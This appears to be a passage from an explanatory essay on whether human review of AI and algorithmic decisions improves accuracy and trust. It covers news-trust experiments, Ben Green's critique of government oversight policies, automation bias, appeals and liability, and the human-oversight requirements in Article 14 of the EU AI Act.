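A much larger experiment measured behaviour but didn't mention review. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or an AI-generated image. On average, the image made little difference to whether people wanted the outlet's newsletter. But demand was about 10 percentage points lower among people who *believed* the image came from AI, even if it was a real photograph. The researchers didn't control what people believed, so people who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect AI. Labelling the images did little to correct mistaken beliefs.

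A note about human review would presumably have the same problem, since it can reassure only readers who notice and believe it. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that many readers intensely distrust any use of AI in journalism, and such a note may do nothing to reassure them.

Findings about news may not apply to medicine or public services. A patient may know the doctor who checked a message, and someone who is refused a benefit can't switch to another welfare office. Either might care more than a newspaper reader about whether a person was involved.

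### When the added trust is deserved

A "checked by a person" label is of little use to readers unless they know how well such reviewers do. In the used-car experiment, review made the final answers less accurate, so the label would have been true, but readers should have trusted the answers less because of it. On the translations that subject experts edited, the same label would have been a good reason for more trust.

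In the news experiment, the detailed note on the mostly AI-written articles said that human editors had reviewed the final version. But Prajod and colleagues used ChatGPT's text without edits, apart from cutting a paragraph where an article was too long. That is normal for an experiment, but participants had no way to tell that the text was unedited, and readers of a real newspaper wouldn't have one either.

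Organisations can mislead themselves too. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that an institution only observes the errors its reviewers detect. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. They report 120 and miss 80. If they become busier and catch only 20%, they report 40 and miss 160. Reported errors fall by two thirds, so the AI appears to be improving, even though twice as many errors get through. Reviewers' confidence may not reveal the problem either. In the study of web-browsing agents, one display made people more confident about the errors they missed.

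### Oversight as an excuse

Governments often treat human review as a condition for using an algorithm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that call for human review, most of them proposed or enacted laws. Green argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require, and that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or unjust systems.

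Some of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an official who approves everything without reading it is enough to get around them. Others leave the final decision to a person's discretion. But London police considered facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were, and when American judges depart from risk scores, they often detain people the tool would have released.

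The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight, but none of those in the survey defines it. Some guidance treats nearly constant agreement between a reviewer and the algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. This could encourage reviewers to override correct outputs. If a system is right in 95% of cases and the reviewer overrules it in 10%, at least half of those overrides must replace a correct output.

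Green attributes the difficulty to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation, in which organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than people, then ask people to check the machine.

Green's second argument is about who takes the blame. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did a bad job, but they hadn't chosen the system. *Flow-by-Flow* cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs responsibility without meaningful control.

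Wisconsin's supreme court ran into the same trouble when it allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over sentences. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because, it said, the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score can't improve sentences without changing some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it isn't allowed to change any.

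Green would instead require an agency to publish a written case for using the algorithm, including evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before adopting it. Under this proposal, the agency should rely on people alone where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. It could rely mostly on the algorithm where the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy.

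The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. Experts who edited translations fixed most of the errors, and the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled varied greatly in their results. Green also cites a study in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But the proposal doesn't depend on that claim. If review helps in some settings and does harm in others, an agency needs evidence about its own setting. Green is also right that even perfect checking would not settle whether a government should use a system, since facial recognition that never made a mistake could still be an unacceptable form of surveillance.

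### Reasons other than accuracy

One reply to Green is that review can be worth having even if it doesn't make outputs more accurate, because it can give people a chance to appeal, respect their dignity, and ensure that somebody is legally responsible. Green shares many of these concerns, but each calls for a particular kind of review, and a quick approval doesn't address any of them.

An appeal is useful only if the reviewer can listen to the person affected and change the decision. That person may supply facts the algorithm lacked. Appeals also direct reviewers towards likely errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and half of the people who received a wrong decision appeal, along with 5% of the others. About a third of the appeals will then concern wrong decisions, although only one in 20 of all decisions is wrong. But people don't appeal mistakes in their own favour. Green also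 notes that many people lack the means or knowledge to appeal, and that the harm may come before the remedy. Honeycutt and colleagues cite psychological research in which people trusted a decision process more if they had a say in it, but less if the decision-makers ignored them. An appeal process that never changes decisions could therefore be worse for trust than having none.

The argument from dignity is that a person should not be treated only as a set of data points. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, and Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. Even if a formula would be right just as often, someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want an official to consider their circumstances rather than click "approve" after ten seconds.

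Legal responsibility is the reason that depends least on inspecting outputs. A patient harmed by a wrong letter needs someone to be responsible for it, but that doesn't have to be the last person who looked at it. The hospital could be responsible for a system it chose, just as a manufacturer can be liable for a product that nobody inspected individually.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit. Under Article 14, the companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures should be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

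Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its abilities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, including any tendency to over-rely on the output. Under a separate article, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

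Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to review every output. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

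The Act's mention of over-reliance improves on the older rules that Green criticised, which assumed that a person's presence was enough. But knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily enable people to resist it, as the trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggested. Green cites evidence that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the system.

Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum correction rate or a maximum spoiling rate, or require anyone to compare reviewed outputs with unreviewed ones. The Act's separate accuracy requirement applies to the AI system, not to the people checking it. A company could therefore provide clear instructions, an override control and a stop button, and still have reviewers who make the outputs worse. The best legal basis for demanding better evidence is probably the word "effectively". A regulator could reasonably ask how a company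 knows its overseers are effective if it has never measured how many errors they catch and how many they add.
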